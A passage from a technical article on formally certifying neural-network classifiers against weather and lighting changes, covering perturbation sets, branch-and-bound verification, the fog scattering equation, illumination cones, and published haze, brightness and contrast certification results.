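# Certifying robustness to weather and lighting when the model of variation is learned

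## What a robustness certificate proves, and why weather is hard to state

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the right answer, or at least an unchanged one, on every input in a stated set. Some methods prove this outright, others at a stated level of confidence. Research on neural network verification has mostly used sets that a short formula can define, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by a small amount in each pixel. Snow, fog, low sun and darkness change outdoor images much more, and no known formula turns one photograph into all the photographs of the same scene under those conditions. Some researchers therefore train a generative model to imitate these changes and certify networks on the images it can produce. How well such a certificate applies outdoors depends on how closely the model imitates the weather.

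*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) uses two photographs of a street sign, one taken on a sunny day and one in a snowstorm, to illustrate what it calls natural variation: the images look quite different but show the same sign. A classifier, a network that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, may label the sunny image correctly and the snowy one wrongly. Running it on both photographs shows only how it labels those two images. The same sign under lighter snow, or with the flakes elsewhere in the frame, is a different input, and the classifier may label it differently. Proving that the classifier reads this sign correctly in any snow requires defining which images count as the sign in snow, then showing that it labels all of them correctly.

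### The perturbation set and the certificate

The first half of that task is to define a perturbation set. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, describe it informally as the set S(x) of examples that people consider equivalent to an input x. Write f for the classifier and y for the correct label. A certificate then proves the statement

for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) = y.

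This statement, together with the definition of S(x), is the specification. A weaker version replaces y with f(x), the network's own answer at x. It guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is correct.

In the standard case S(x) is a ball of pixel noise, {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}, where δ is the change to the image and ε is the largest size allowed. The most common measure of size limits the change to each colour value separately. With ε = 2/255, each value may move up or down by at most two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the ball holds up to 5³⁰⁷² distinct images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. A proof is needed because there are too many images to check one at a time.

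Unlike a certificate, a test score only counts correct answers on a finite sample. Testers can make the sample harder by searching S(x) for a misclassified image, usually by following the gradient of the network's error. Finding one disproves the specification, but a failed search leaves the question open. Robust training doesn't provide a certificate either. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the worst member of S(x) for each training image, but training algorithms only approximate that worst member, by sampling or by taking a few gradient steps. The resulting network may well be robust, but showing that it is requires a separate proof.

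The gap between these measures can be large. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a network trained specifically to be easy to certify on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. The verification program α,β-CROWN, given up to 1,000 seconds per image, proved the correct label over the whole ball of radius 2/255 for 66.04% of the test images and ran out of time on 6.58%. The network labelled about another 11% correctly, but the ball around each of those contains an image that it labels wrongly. For a network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255, accuracy was 57.19% and the certified share was 35.49%. Each certificate covers only one test image and its neighbours, so the certified share is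 a statistic over a sample and proves nothing about a new photograph.

### How a verifier finds a proof

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or to find a counterexample, an input in S(x) that the network gets wrong. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes one family of methods as executing the network on an infinite set of inputs at once. The simplest of these is interval arithmetic, which *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) sets out. A network is a chain of simple functions, called layers. Given a lowest and highest value for each input, the verifier computes a lowest and highest value for each output of the first layer, passes these to the second, and continues to the end. The resulting ranges are an over-approximation, meaning that they contain every output the network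 can produce and usually some that it cannot. If this larger set contains only right answers, the specification holds.

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show where the method gets stuck. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes in brightness of two pixels, each anywhere between −1 and 1. The two neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. The score of the correct class minus that of its rival is m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. The network is right wherever m is above 0, so the verifier has to show that m stays above 0 over the whole square of inputs.

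Interval arithmetic fails here. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range from −2 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 2, and the bound is m ≥ 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. This bound is too loose because h₁ and h₂ cannot both equal 2 for the same input, since h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

Current verifiers keep track of such dependencies by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. Only "unstable" neurons, whose input can be either negative or positive, need this approximation. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the neuron's input range, which gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x₂, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 and m ≥ −0.5. This bound is tighter but still inconclusive, because at the input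 (1, 0) the lines allow each neuron to output 1.5, for a margin of −0.5. In the real network, each neuron outputs 1 there and the margin is 0.5. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, call such a point a spurious counterexample, one that exists only in the over-approximation.

The remedy is to split the problem into cases by the sign of a neuron's input, because the ReLU is exactly linear within each case.

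- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, then h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is at most 2, m ≥ 0.5 and this case is closed.
- If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂. With the line still standing in for h₂, the bound remains −0.5, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂.
  - If that is zero or more, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2, and m ≥ 0.5.
  - If it is negative, h₂ = 0 and h₁ ≤ 2, and again m ≥ 0.5.

Every case now has a bound above 0, so together they form a proof. If the constant were 1.8 instead of 2.5, the real network would give m = −0.2 at the input (1, 0), and the verifier could return that input as a genuine counterexample.

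This alternation between bounding and splitting is called branch-and-bound, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of most modern verifiers. A verifier could instead split the input ranges, but an image has thousands of inputs, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that splitting on neurons is far more efficient. It can still be slow, because each unstable neuron may double the number of cases. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number can grow exponentially in the worst case, because the underlying problem is NP-hard (no known method solves all instances of it quickly). A verifier may therefore time out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, which leaves the specification undecided.

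### Soundness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes this as a user always being able to trust a "yes" from the program. Branch-and-bound is sound as long as the bounds in every case are sound. Verifiers therefore over-approximate, since ranges that are too narrow can yield a false proof, while ranges that are too wide make verification slower or leave the result inconclusive. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, estimates a network's output range from sampled inputs and so may miss the extremes; its developer describes its proofs as high-confidence but unsound.

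Verifiers are software and can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout, and deducts 150 for an incorrect result. Some of its problems exist only to catch unsound programs. In one set, the designer translated 100 logic formulas into small networks, half with a counterexample and half without, so the right verdict is known in advance. Another set includes counterexamples that ordinary searches have trouble finding. On the 3,373 problems of the main track, which range from image classification to aircraft collision avoidance, the winning α,β-CROWN returned 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers counted one of its results as incorrect. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108 with no incorrect result. Many algorithms, even sound ones, assume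 exact real arithmetic, but a network running on a computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues warn that verdicts very close to a decision boundary can depend on that rounding.

### The missing formula for weather

These methods can't be applied until S(x) is defined, and the competition's traffic-sign problems illustrate how hard that can be. The researchers who proposed the problems chose a German collection of sign photographs and named shade, faded colour and lighting among the things that make it difficult, but all 45 specifications they wrote concern pixel noise, at five different radii.

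A bigger noise ball would not capture snow either. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white flake in front of a dark part of the sign changes those pixels by nearly 1, so any ball around the sunny photograph that contains the snowy one needs a radius near 1. But a uniform mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every image, so it would belong to the balls around both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign, and no classifier can give it both labels. S(x) should therefore include the snowy image but not the grey one, which a limit on the change per pixel cannot achieve.

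A variation model can separate them. It is a function G(x, z) that turns image x into a version of it under other conditions, with z selecting the condition. The perturbation set is everything G produces as z ranges over a bounded region. Robey and colleagues point out that pixel noise is the special case G(x, z) = x + z. For rotation, z is an angle and G applies the rotation matrix. They also model the background colour of handwritten digits with a few lines of code that replace every pixel with a value of 12 or less by a chosen colour. This works because the original background is known to be black. Snow has no such shortcut. A formula for it would have to place flakes in front of the sign and settle snow on its rim, and one flat image does not contain all the information this requires.

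The claim that nobody has such a formula goes back, in this literature, to 2020, when Robey and colleagues wrote that there are "no analytic models that describe how to change the weather conditions in images" and concluded that the model must come from data. In the same year, Wong and Kolter wrote more generally that real-world changes are often "virtually impossible to write down" as equations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's 2024 doctoral thesis, repeats the point about weather, but in a chapter based on the 2020 paper, so it adds no independent support. All of these researchers report that a formula is missing, and none gives an argument that one is impossible. Some of their wording is also weaker. Elsewhere, the 2020 paper says that models of this kind are unknown or too costly to obtain, and Wu and colleagues say only that a simple expression for varying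 snow would be challenging to find. The defensible claim is that nobody has published a formula that takes a single photograph and returns the full set of images that real weather could make of it. Partial formulas do exist, particularly for fog.

### What training needs and what a certificate needs

Robey and colleagues wanted a variation model for training better classifiers, and an imperfect model is good enough for that. If it generates plausible snow most of the time, the classifier trains on harder examples and improves. In their experiments, classifiers did better when trained with better variation models. They acknowledged that nothing guarantees that a learned model will always reflect natural conditions, and left open how accurate it has to be. For training, accuracy is a matter of degree, but a certificate is a claim about every image in a set. If the model cannot generate some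 kind of snow that falls on real signs, the certificate does not cover that snow, however realistic the model's other images are.

Wong and Kolter define one property for worst-case proofs and another for training. For a real pair of images, x and its altered version x̃, a perturbation set has the "necessary subset" property at error δ if it contains some x′ whose distance from x̃ is less than δ. They require this property when the set represents an adversary's options. "Sufficient likelihood" requires the model to assign real alterations a high enough probability when it is sampled at random, which matters when the samples are used as extra training data. A set that contains a rare blizzard but almost never produces it in sampling is acceptable for a worst-case proof but poor for training.

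Even the necessary subset property is weaker than a certificate requires. It allows the learned set S(x) to come close to a real image x̃ without containing it, whereas a noise ball contains all of its members exactly and so has zero error. A proof about S(x) does not extend to an image just outside it. To cover x̃, the specification would also have to include a noise ball of radius δ around every member of S(x), which would make the proof harder to find.

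Certification against a learned model therefore involves two separate questions. The first is whether a verifier can prove that f(x′) = y for every x′ in the learned perturbation set. This is a mathematical problem about two networks, the generator that renders the weather and the classifier that classifies the resulting image. Wu and colleagues join them into a single network whose input is the latent code z, a short vector of numbers that determines the weather. Whether the verifier succeeds depends on the size of the networks, the kinds of neuron in them and the time available.

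The other question is whether the proof holds for real snow. Let W(x) be the set of images that real snow could make of the scene in x. The proof covers them all if W(x) lies inside S(x), but a verifier cannot check this because W(x) has no formal definition. Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as the generator in the specification. They add that a failed proof is at least informative, because it comes with a counterexample image that a person can inspect to judge whether the classifier misread believable snow or the generator drew something that no weather would produce. A successful proof comes with no such image, so if the generator has left out a kind of snow, only photographs of real snow can reveal the omission.

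## The physics of fog and light, and what one photograph leaves out

Physics provides equations for several effects of weather, including good ones for daytime fog and changes in lighting, so the claim that weather has no formula needs qualifying. But applying these equations requires information that a single photograph does not record, such as the distance to every surface in view and how each surface reflects light.

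### The fog equation

Fog consists of small water droplets suspended in the air, and they alter an image in two ways. They scatter away part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, which dims the object, and they scatter daylight towards the camera, which lays a pale veil over it. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, write the standard description, the atmospheric scattering model, as

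I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

I is the brightness of one pixel in the foggy image, and J is the brightness that pixel would have without the fog. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. d is the distance in metres from the camera to the surface shown in that pixel, and β measures the density of the fog. The transmission t is the fraction of the surface's light that reaches the camera. In a colour image, the equation applies to each colour channel separately.

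Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, define visibility as the greatest distance at which t is at least 0.05. For a density of β per metre, this distance is 2.996/β metres. Meteorologists define fog as reducing visibility to less than 1 km, so β in fog is at least about 0.003 per metre.

For a dark grey surface with J = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, in fog with A = 0.8, the pixel value depends on distance and density as follows.

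| Distance | Thin fog (β = 0.01, visibility 300 m) | Thick fog (β = 0.05, visibility 60 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | t = 0.90, I = 0.26 | t = 0.61, I = 0.44 |
| 60 m | t = 0.55, I = 0.47 | t = 0.05, I = 0.77 |

At 60 m in the thick fog, the surface has almost the same brightness as the fog. Two surfaces of the same colour have different pixel values if they are at different distances, so lowering the contrast of the whole photograph does not reproduce fog.

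If J, A and d are known for every pixel, the perturbation set is all the images that the equation gives as β runs from 0 to, say, 0.05. A single number determines the image, as the angle does for rotation, and researchers have certified networks against simplified haze of this kind. To that extent, Robey and colleagues go too far in saying that no analytic model exists for changing the weather in an image.

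### Distances, uneven fog and the camera

The distances are the hardest of these inputs to obtain. Sakaridis and colleagues added fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes taken with a stereo camera, which photographs each scene from two slightly different positions. Matching the two photographs gives an estimate of distance, but theirs had severe errors and large holes. They first discarded the estimate wherever the colours of matching points differed by more than 12/255. They then divided each image into about 2,000 patches, fitted a plane to every patch with enough valid distances, and gave each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. This produced 550 carefully refined foggy images and 20,000 others.

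The repair was incomplete. *SynFog* (2024) reports holes and breaks in the fog of these images and attributes them to errors in the distances. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) applied the same equation to computer-rendered streets, where the distance of every pixel is known exactly, and reports far more realistic fog. Going by the table above, if the repair fills a hole in a sign 10 m away with the distance of a building 60 m away, the pixel in thick fog comes out at 0.77 instead of 0.44, and that part of the sign nearly disappears.

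The equation also assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere. Ding and colleagues recorded more than 40 minutes of driving in real fog, and in one sequence the car enters a patch where the fog suddenly thickens. If density varies along the line of sight, the product βd becomes the total amount of fog between camera and surface. Each pixel may have its own total, so one number no longer determines the image. Ding and colleagues also estimate that thick fog tends to weaken red light more than blue and thin fog does the opposite, so the three colour channels need different values of β. The atmospheric light varies too, as the sky in their real images is not uniform in colour, especially at dawn. At night a single value of A generally fails because the light comes from lamps in different places. Narasimhan and Nayar (2003), in *Shedding Light on the Weather*, developed a separate model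 for the glow that forms around light sources in fog, mist and rain.

The equation describes amounts of light, but cameras usually store brightness along a curve, called gamma correction, that lightens dark tones. Mixing J = 0.2 and A = 0.8 in equal parts gives 0.5, which a camera with a typical gamma of 2.2 stores as 186 on the scale from 0 to 255. Applying the equation directly to the stored values of J and A gives 177. This error of about nine steps exceeds the two steps allowed by a noise ball of radius 2/255. According to Ding and colleagues, almost all work on estimating or removing fog ignores this curve. They measured it for their own camera in a laboratory, by photographing 20 levels of brightness and recording the optical power at each, and found that ignoring the curve biases estimates of β.

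J is the scene as it would look without the droplets but under the light of the foggy day, so it is not simply the clear photograph. A photograph taken in sunshine contains hard shadows, and using it as J in the equation leaves them in the foggy image, although diffuse light would have removed most of them.

All these simplifications make the computed image differ from a real one by an amount that is hard to measure. Ding and colleagues could compare their estimates of β with true values only on synthetic fog, because nobody can obtain the true values for images taken outdoors. They judged their results on real fog by eye. Sakaridis and colleagues improved recognition in real fog by training on their synthetic images, but a certificate for real fog would need a bound on that difference, which none of this work provides.

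### Testing on a scale of metres

The equation is already useful for testing because it lets fog be measured in metres of visibility. Benchmarks commonly follow ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs, in grading image damage on a unitless scale from 1 to 5. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) used visibility instead. They took 1,000 everyday photographs, estimated the distances in each with a neural network, and applied the fog equation to make eight versions, halving the visibility each time from 250 m down to 1.95 m. Five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, then had to choose the name of a marked object from four options.

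Accuracy stayed close to its clear-weather value until visibility dropped to about 60 m, then fell sharply. One model, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on clear images, 97% at 62.5 m, 74% at 15.6 m and 25%, the rate for guessing, at 3.9 m. The five models' accuracy fell halfway to chance at visibilities between 12.1 and 15.9 m. Matched by the contrast they leave in the image, the five ImageNet-C grades correspond to median visibilities of 110 to 55 m, so every model scored within five percentage points of its clear-weather accuracy on all of them. The ImageNet-C haze also does not depend on distance, and the visibility equivalent to a single grade differed by a factor of six to eight between photographs.

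These visibilities depend on the estimated distances, whose scale Fauzan and Surya did not verify. Distance and density enter the equation only as a product, so if the true distances were all twice the estimates, every visibility would double. For the same reason, the range of 12 to 16 m partly reflects how close things stand in these photographs, where the typical distance is about 14 m, and it would not apply to a road sign 60 m away. Fauzan and Surya calculate visibility as 3.912/β, the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. The thick fog in the table has a visibility of 78 m by this definition and 60 m by the one Sakaridis and colleagues use.

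With a scale in metres, a specification could set limits that a driver or an engineer can check, such as "all fog with a visibility of at least 60 m", provided it states which definition of visibility it uses. But the distances came from a network trained on other images, so even this use of the physical equation relies on a learned model.

### How light adds up

Lighting follows a simpler rule than fog. If a street lamp alone produces one image of a scene and a car's headlamps alone produce another, both together produce the pixel-by-pixel sum of those images. Doubling a lamp's power doubles its contribution. This is exact when the scene and camera stay fixed and the sensor's output is proportional to the light it receives.

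Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998) treat an image with n pixels as a point in n-dimensional space. In *What Is the Set of Images of an Object Under All Possible Illumination Conditions?*, they prove that the images of an object under all possible lighting form a convex cone, meaning that adding two images in the set, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another image in the set. The proof holds for objects of any shape and material.

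A verifier could use this directly. Suppose a photographer takes k pictures x₁, …, x_k of a scene, each with a different lamp switched on. Every mixture of those lamps gives the image

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_k x_k,

where each a is the power of a lamp relative to its power in the photograph. If two pixels have the values (0.6, 0.2) under one lamp and (0.1, 0.5) under another, then both lamps at half power give (0.35, 0.35). With a lower and upper limit on each a, the perturbation set is a box of k numbers followed by a linear map, and a linear map is what an ordinary network layer computes. The verifier could place this layer in front of the classifier and treat the lamp powers as the input, with no approximation of the lighting at all.

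Light can come from infinitely many directions, however, so k has no obvious limit. Matte surfaces help. A perfectly matte, or Lambertian, surface looks equally bright from every viewpoint, and its brightness depends only on the angle at which light strikes it. For a convex matte object and one distant lamp, Belhumeur and Kriegman write the image as

x = max(Bs, 0).

The vector s gives the direction and strength of the lamp. Each row of the matrix B belongs to one pixel and combines the direction the surface faces with its albedo, the fraction of light it reflects. A negative value in the product Bs means that the surface faces away from the lamp, and the maximum replaces it with 0, which is black shadow.

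B has only three columns, so three photographs under different lamps can determine the whole cone, although strongly curved objects may need five. Belhumeur and Kriegman tried this on a human face, which is neither convex nor perfectly matte. They used six photographs with almost no shadow to compute images of the face under one, two or three new lamps, and the computed images included a sharp shadow along the ridge of the nose.

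The cone may have as many dimensions as there are directions in which parts of the surface face, but it lies close to a linear space with far fewer. This is because a matte surface collects light from half of all directions at once, which blurs fine detail in the lighting. As *Nine Points of Light* recounts, Basri and Jacobs proved that a nine-dimensional linear space closely approximates the cone of a convex matte object. The nine dimensions correspond to the spherical harmonics of degree below three, which are the smoothest patterns of light on a sphere: one uniform, three that vary from one side to the other, and five slightly finer ones. Ramamoorthi finds in *Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability* that five dimensions come very close for images from a single viewpoint.

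Nine numbers are few enough for a verifier to handle, but the nine-dimensional space only approximates the set of real images. It includes images that would require negative amounts of light. Including them is safe, as with any over-approximation, but it can make the proof fail. The space also misses real images that lie slightly outside it, so a sound specification would have to add a noise ball wide enough to reach them.

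Outdoor photographs depart from these assumptions in several ways. Shadows that one object casts on another do less harm than gloss, because the contributions of separate lights still add and the images still form a cone. *Nine Points of Light* reports that a space of slightly more dimensions remains a good approximation. On a glossy surface, highlights move as the lamp moves, and Belhumeur and Kriegman note that determining an unknown reflectance exactly could take infinitely many photographs. In the extreme case of a mirror, the image can be anything.

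The contributions of separate lights to a pixel's value no longer add up once the sensor saturates. Two lamps that each give a pixel the value 0.7 together give the maximum of 1, not 1.4. Gamma correction and automatic exposure also prevent simple addition. A verifier can include a known limit or brightness curve as one more function, but someone has to measure it, and Ding and colleagues knew of no earlier foggy driving dataset that supplied such measurements.

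The biggest obstacle is obtaining the several photographs the method requires, all of the same static scene in different light. On the road, a network gets only one view of a new sign, with cars and leaves moving around it.

### Rain, snow and wet roads

Ding and colleagues restrict the fog equation to daytime fog, mist and haze. Raindrops and snowflakes are spread too unevenly and change too quickly for a smooth average density to describe them.

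Each raindrop follows simple physics. It bends light like a small ball of water, and it moves during the exposure, so it appears as a streak. A large raindrop falls at about 9 metres per second, so in a hundredth of a second it leaves a streak 9 cm long. One streak could be calculated from the drop's position, size and speed, but modelling a shower would require these numbers for thousands of drops, and the brightness of each depends on the light behind and around it.

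The effects that weather leaves behind are harder to express as equations. The shape of settled snow depends on hours of snowfall, wind and melting, and on surfaces that may be hidden from the camera. A wet road is a partial mirror and can reflect a traffic light or a shop window outside the frame. A drop of water on the lens bends light from a wide angle into a small blot, including light from outside the frame. Graphics software can simulate such effects in a virtual scene whose shapes, materials and lamps are all specified, but a photograph doesn't record all the light that the simulation needs.

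### Many scenes fit one photograph

A single photograph does not determine even the visible part of a scene. Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs point out in *In Search of Illumination Invariants* that an evenly lit flat board with an image painted on it reproduces that image. A photograph of a street could therefore be a photograph of a poster of a street. Fog would hide the far end of a real street first, but it would veil all parts of a poster facing the camera almost equally.

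Two photographs do not settle whether they show the same object. *Comparing Images Under Variable Illumination* (Jacobs, Belhumeur and Basri, 1998) showed that for any two images, some perfectly matte object could have produced both under some pair of lightings. Chen and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that, for almost any two distant lamps, there is a smooth matte surface that gives the first image under one lamp and the second under the other. Their theorem covers smooth images with no completely black pixels and does not account for light that bounces between parts of the surface.

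A single row of pixels shows how the construction works. Let I be the image with the lamp at the far left, level with the surface, and J the image with an equally strong lamp behind the camera. Suppose the surface rises towards the camera from left to right with slope p, and has albedo ρ. The rule for matte surfaces gives

I = ρp/√(1 + p²) and J = ρ/√(1 + p²).

Dividing the first equation by the second gives p = I/J, and substituting this gives ρ = √(I² + J²). Any two positive brightness values therefore determine a slope and an albedo. If the row's brightness values are (0.3, 0.4) in the first image and (0.4, 0.3) in the second, the slopes are 0.75 and 1.33 and the albedo is 0.5 at both pixels. The surface is an evenly painted grey slope that gets steeper, and because it rises all the way, no part of it casts a shadow on another. In two dimensions, Chen and colleagues solve a differential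 equation to fit the slopes together into a continuous surface.

This makes it hard to derive a perturbation set from physics alone. Let x be a photograph of a stop sign, and let S(x) contain every image that any scene consistent with x could produce in other light. Some oddly shaped and painted surface looks like the stop sign under one lamp and, at least to a very close approximation, like a speed-limit sign under another. S(x) would then contain both images, the same conflict that rules out very large noise balls. A usable set has to exclude such surfaces, but the laws of optics allow them. Chen and colleagues therefore turned to probability. Using 1,280 images of 20 objects, they found that the direction in which brightness changes most steeply at a point usually varies little with the lighting, and they used this regularity to build a method of comparing faces.

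More photographs reduce the problem if they are known to show the same scene. In *Vision and the Atmosphere*, Narasimhan and Nayar (2002) recover a scene's structure and clear-day colours from two or more images taken in different weather. Ding and colleagues generally need to see the same object from several known distances to estimate the density of fog. Predicting how a scene will look does not always require full knowledge of it. In the formula for matte surfaces, replacing B with BA and s with A⁻¹s, for any invertible 3 × 3 matrix A, leaves the product Bs unchanged. Belhumeur and Kriegman therefore cannot recover an object's true shape from the three photographs they use, but they can predict how it will look under any other distant lamp.

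A formula that derives from one photograph all the images its scene could produce therefore needs, in addition to optics, assumptions about which distances, materials and light sources are common. These assumptions usually come from large collections of other photographs.

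## Certificates for variation written as a formula

If someone can write a variation as a formula with a few parameters, an existing verifier can often certify a network against it with little extra work. Haze is the simplest case. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model it as

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where x is the colour of a pixel in the clear photograph, C is the colour of the haze, and ε sets the density, from 0 for clear air to 1 for haze that hides everything. This is the fog equation with the same transmission, 1 − ε, at every pixel, as though everything in view were equally far away.

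### Haze as a single input

For a given photograph, x and C are fixed and only ε varies. The formula can be written as x′ = x + ε(C − x), which is linear in ε. In white haze (C = 1), for example, a pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 0.8ε. As with the mixtures of lamps, a layer in front of the classifier can compute this. Its weights are C − x, its biases are x, and its only input is ε. The perturbation set is a straight line of images from the clear photograph to blank haze. Because there is only one input, the verifier can also split the range of ε instead of splitting on neurons.

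Paterson and colleagues left the network unchanged and gave the verifier Marabou the same information as four constraints: ε lies between 0 and a limit p, every pixel follows the haze formula, the network computes its scores from those pixels, and some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If no value of ε satisfies all four, the network is right at every haze level up to p. Any value that does satisfy them is a counterexample.

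They trained six classifiers on seven kinds of speed-limit sign from the German collection and six on CIFAR-10, but ran the verifier only on the smallest networks. The smallest sign networks labelled 82% and 85% of clear signs correctly, while those trained on CIFAR-10 labelled fewer than half of the images correctly. For each of 30 images per dataset, they looked for the lowest ε that causes an error. For the six signs they report in detail, the haze level that the networks withstood ranged from 0.23 to 0.83, depending on the image and the network.

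They also searched for the same thresholds by testing single haze levels. The two methods agreed on all 30 signs but disagreed on one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck. The network labels the picture correctly at ε = 0.05, as a car from 0.0723 to at least 0.15, correctly again by 0.18, and as a bird at 0.365. Testing reported 0.365 as the threshold because it used a binary search, which tries the middle of the remaining range each time. After an error at 0.5 and a correct answer at 0.25, the search tested only levels above 0.25, so it missed the earlier failure. The verifier found that failure because it examined the whole range from 0 upwards.

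The upper limit on ε also needs to be chosen carefully. At ε = 1 every photograph becomes the same blank image, which the two most accurate sign classifiers both label as one particular speed limit. Signs with that limit therefore appear almost immune to haze. A certificate for such a sign up to ε = 1 could be correct without being evidence that the network can read the sign.

### Contrast, brightness and colour

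*DeepCert* also has formulas for contrast and blur, but Paterson and colleagues only tested networks against these and proved nothing about them. Their contrast formula is

x′ = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε),

with results below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. The division makes it nonlinear in ε. A change of variable removes the difficulty: with k = 1/(1 − ε), the formula becomes x′ = 0.5 + k(x − 0.5), which is linear in k. The limits are no obstacle either, because ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) equals v between 0 and 1 and stays at the nearest limit outside that range.

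*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against a Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020) introduces Semantify-NN, which uses the extra-layer approach for colour shifts and lighting adjustments. The layers turn a few parameters into an altered image, so verifiers built for pixel noise can search over the parameters instead of the pixels. This works even for hue, the position of a colour on the colour circle. If saturation and lightness stay fixed, the red, green and blue values are each piecewise linear in hue, so a few ReLUs can reproduce them exactly.

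In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, researchers at Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a prototype meant to help pilots during taxiing. The network sorts grey images, 32 pixels square, into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. It has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. The researchers examined the correctly labelled images under three perturbations. Noise changes each pixel independently by up to a set amount. Brightness adds the same number b to every pixel. Contrast replaces x with μ + c(x − μ), which stretches or shrinks each pixel's difference from a typical grey value, μ = 0.2585.

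| Perturbation | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to ±0.5 | 958 (87%) | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, c from 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 (73%) | 306 | 0 |
| Noise, up to ±0.05 | 235 (21%) | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to ±0.1 | 14 (1%) | 829 | 254 |

The brightness and noise rows cover the 1,097 images that stayed within a limit of 80 hours each.

Part of this contrast between noise and brightness follows from the definitions. A uniform brightness shift is noise that changes every pixel by the same amount, so the noise ball of radius 0.5 contains every brightness shift up to 0.5. No network can therefore be more robust to noise than to brightness changes of the same size. The study measured how large the difference is. The network withstood brightness shifts ten times as large as the noise on about four times as many images. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring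 because outdoor light is hard to predict, while engineers can reduce some sensor noise at its source.

But their brightness formula does not model saturation, so pixels of 0.6 and 0.9 can become 1.1 and 1.4 and remain distinguishable. The certificates therefore cover some images that no camera can record and omit overexposed images, which lose detail. Limiting pixel values with the two ReLUs described above would fix this.

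### Fewer calls to the verifier

Elboher and colleagues wanted results for 30 combinations per image, from five levels of noise and six of brightness, and a single query could run for more than six hours. They used monotonicity to reduce the work. The perturbation set for a smaller range lies inside the set for a larger one, so a proof for the larger range also holds for the smaller, and a counterexample in the smaller range is also a counterexample in the larger.

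The algorithm starts with the highest noise level and the smallest brightness range. If the verifier finds a proof, every lower noise level is also safe for that brightness range, and the algorithm moves to the next larger range. If the verifier finds a counterexample, every larger brightness range also fails at that noise level, and the algorithm moves to the next lower level. Each conclusive call settles a whole row or column of the grid, so at most ten calls can replace 30. In practice, the algorithm deduced 59% of the results without calling the verifier. With only one range to vary, a binary search avoided 62% of the calls.

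Elboher and colleagues could safely use binary search because they searched over nested ranges, where a failure never disappears as the range grows. Testing one haze level at a time has no such guarantee, which is why binary search failed on the hazy truck.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, certify robustness to changes of brightness and contrast combined with rotation, scaling and shearing. Rotation makes each pixel's value a curved function of the angle, so they enclose the curve between straight lines. To find the lower line, they sample some angles, fit a line beneath the sampled values, bound how far the true curve could dip below it, and lower the line by that amount. In their example, the first line, 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle, is lowered by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

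On CIFAR-10 this gave proofs for 54.4% of correctly labelled images under rotations of up to 1 degree, scaling and contrast changes of up to 1%, and brightness shifts of up to 0.001, while interval arithmetic gave none. But a brightness shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, far less than a passing cloud would cause.

### Uneven light

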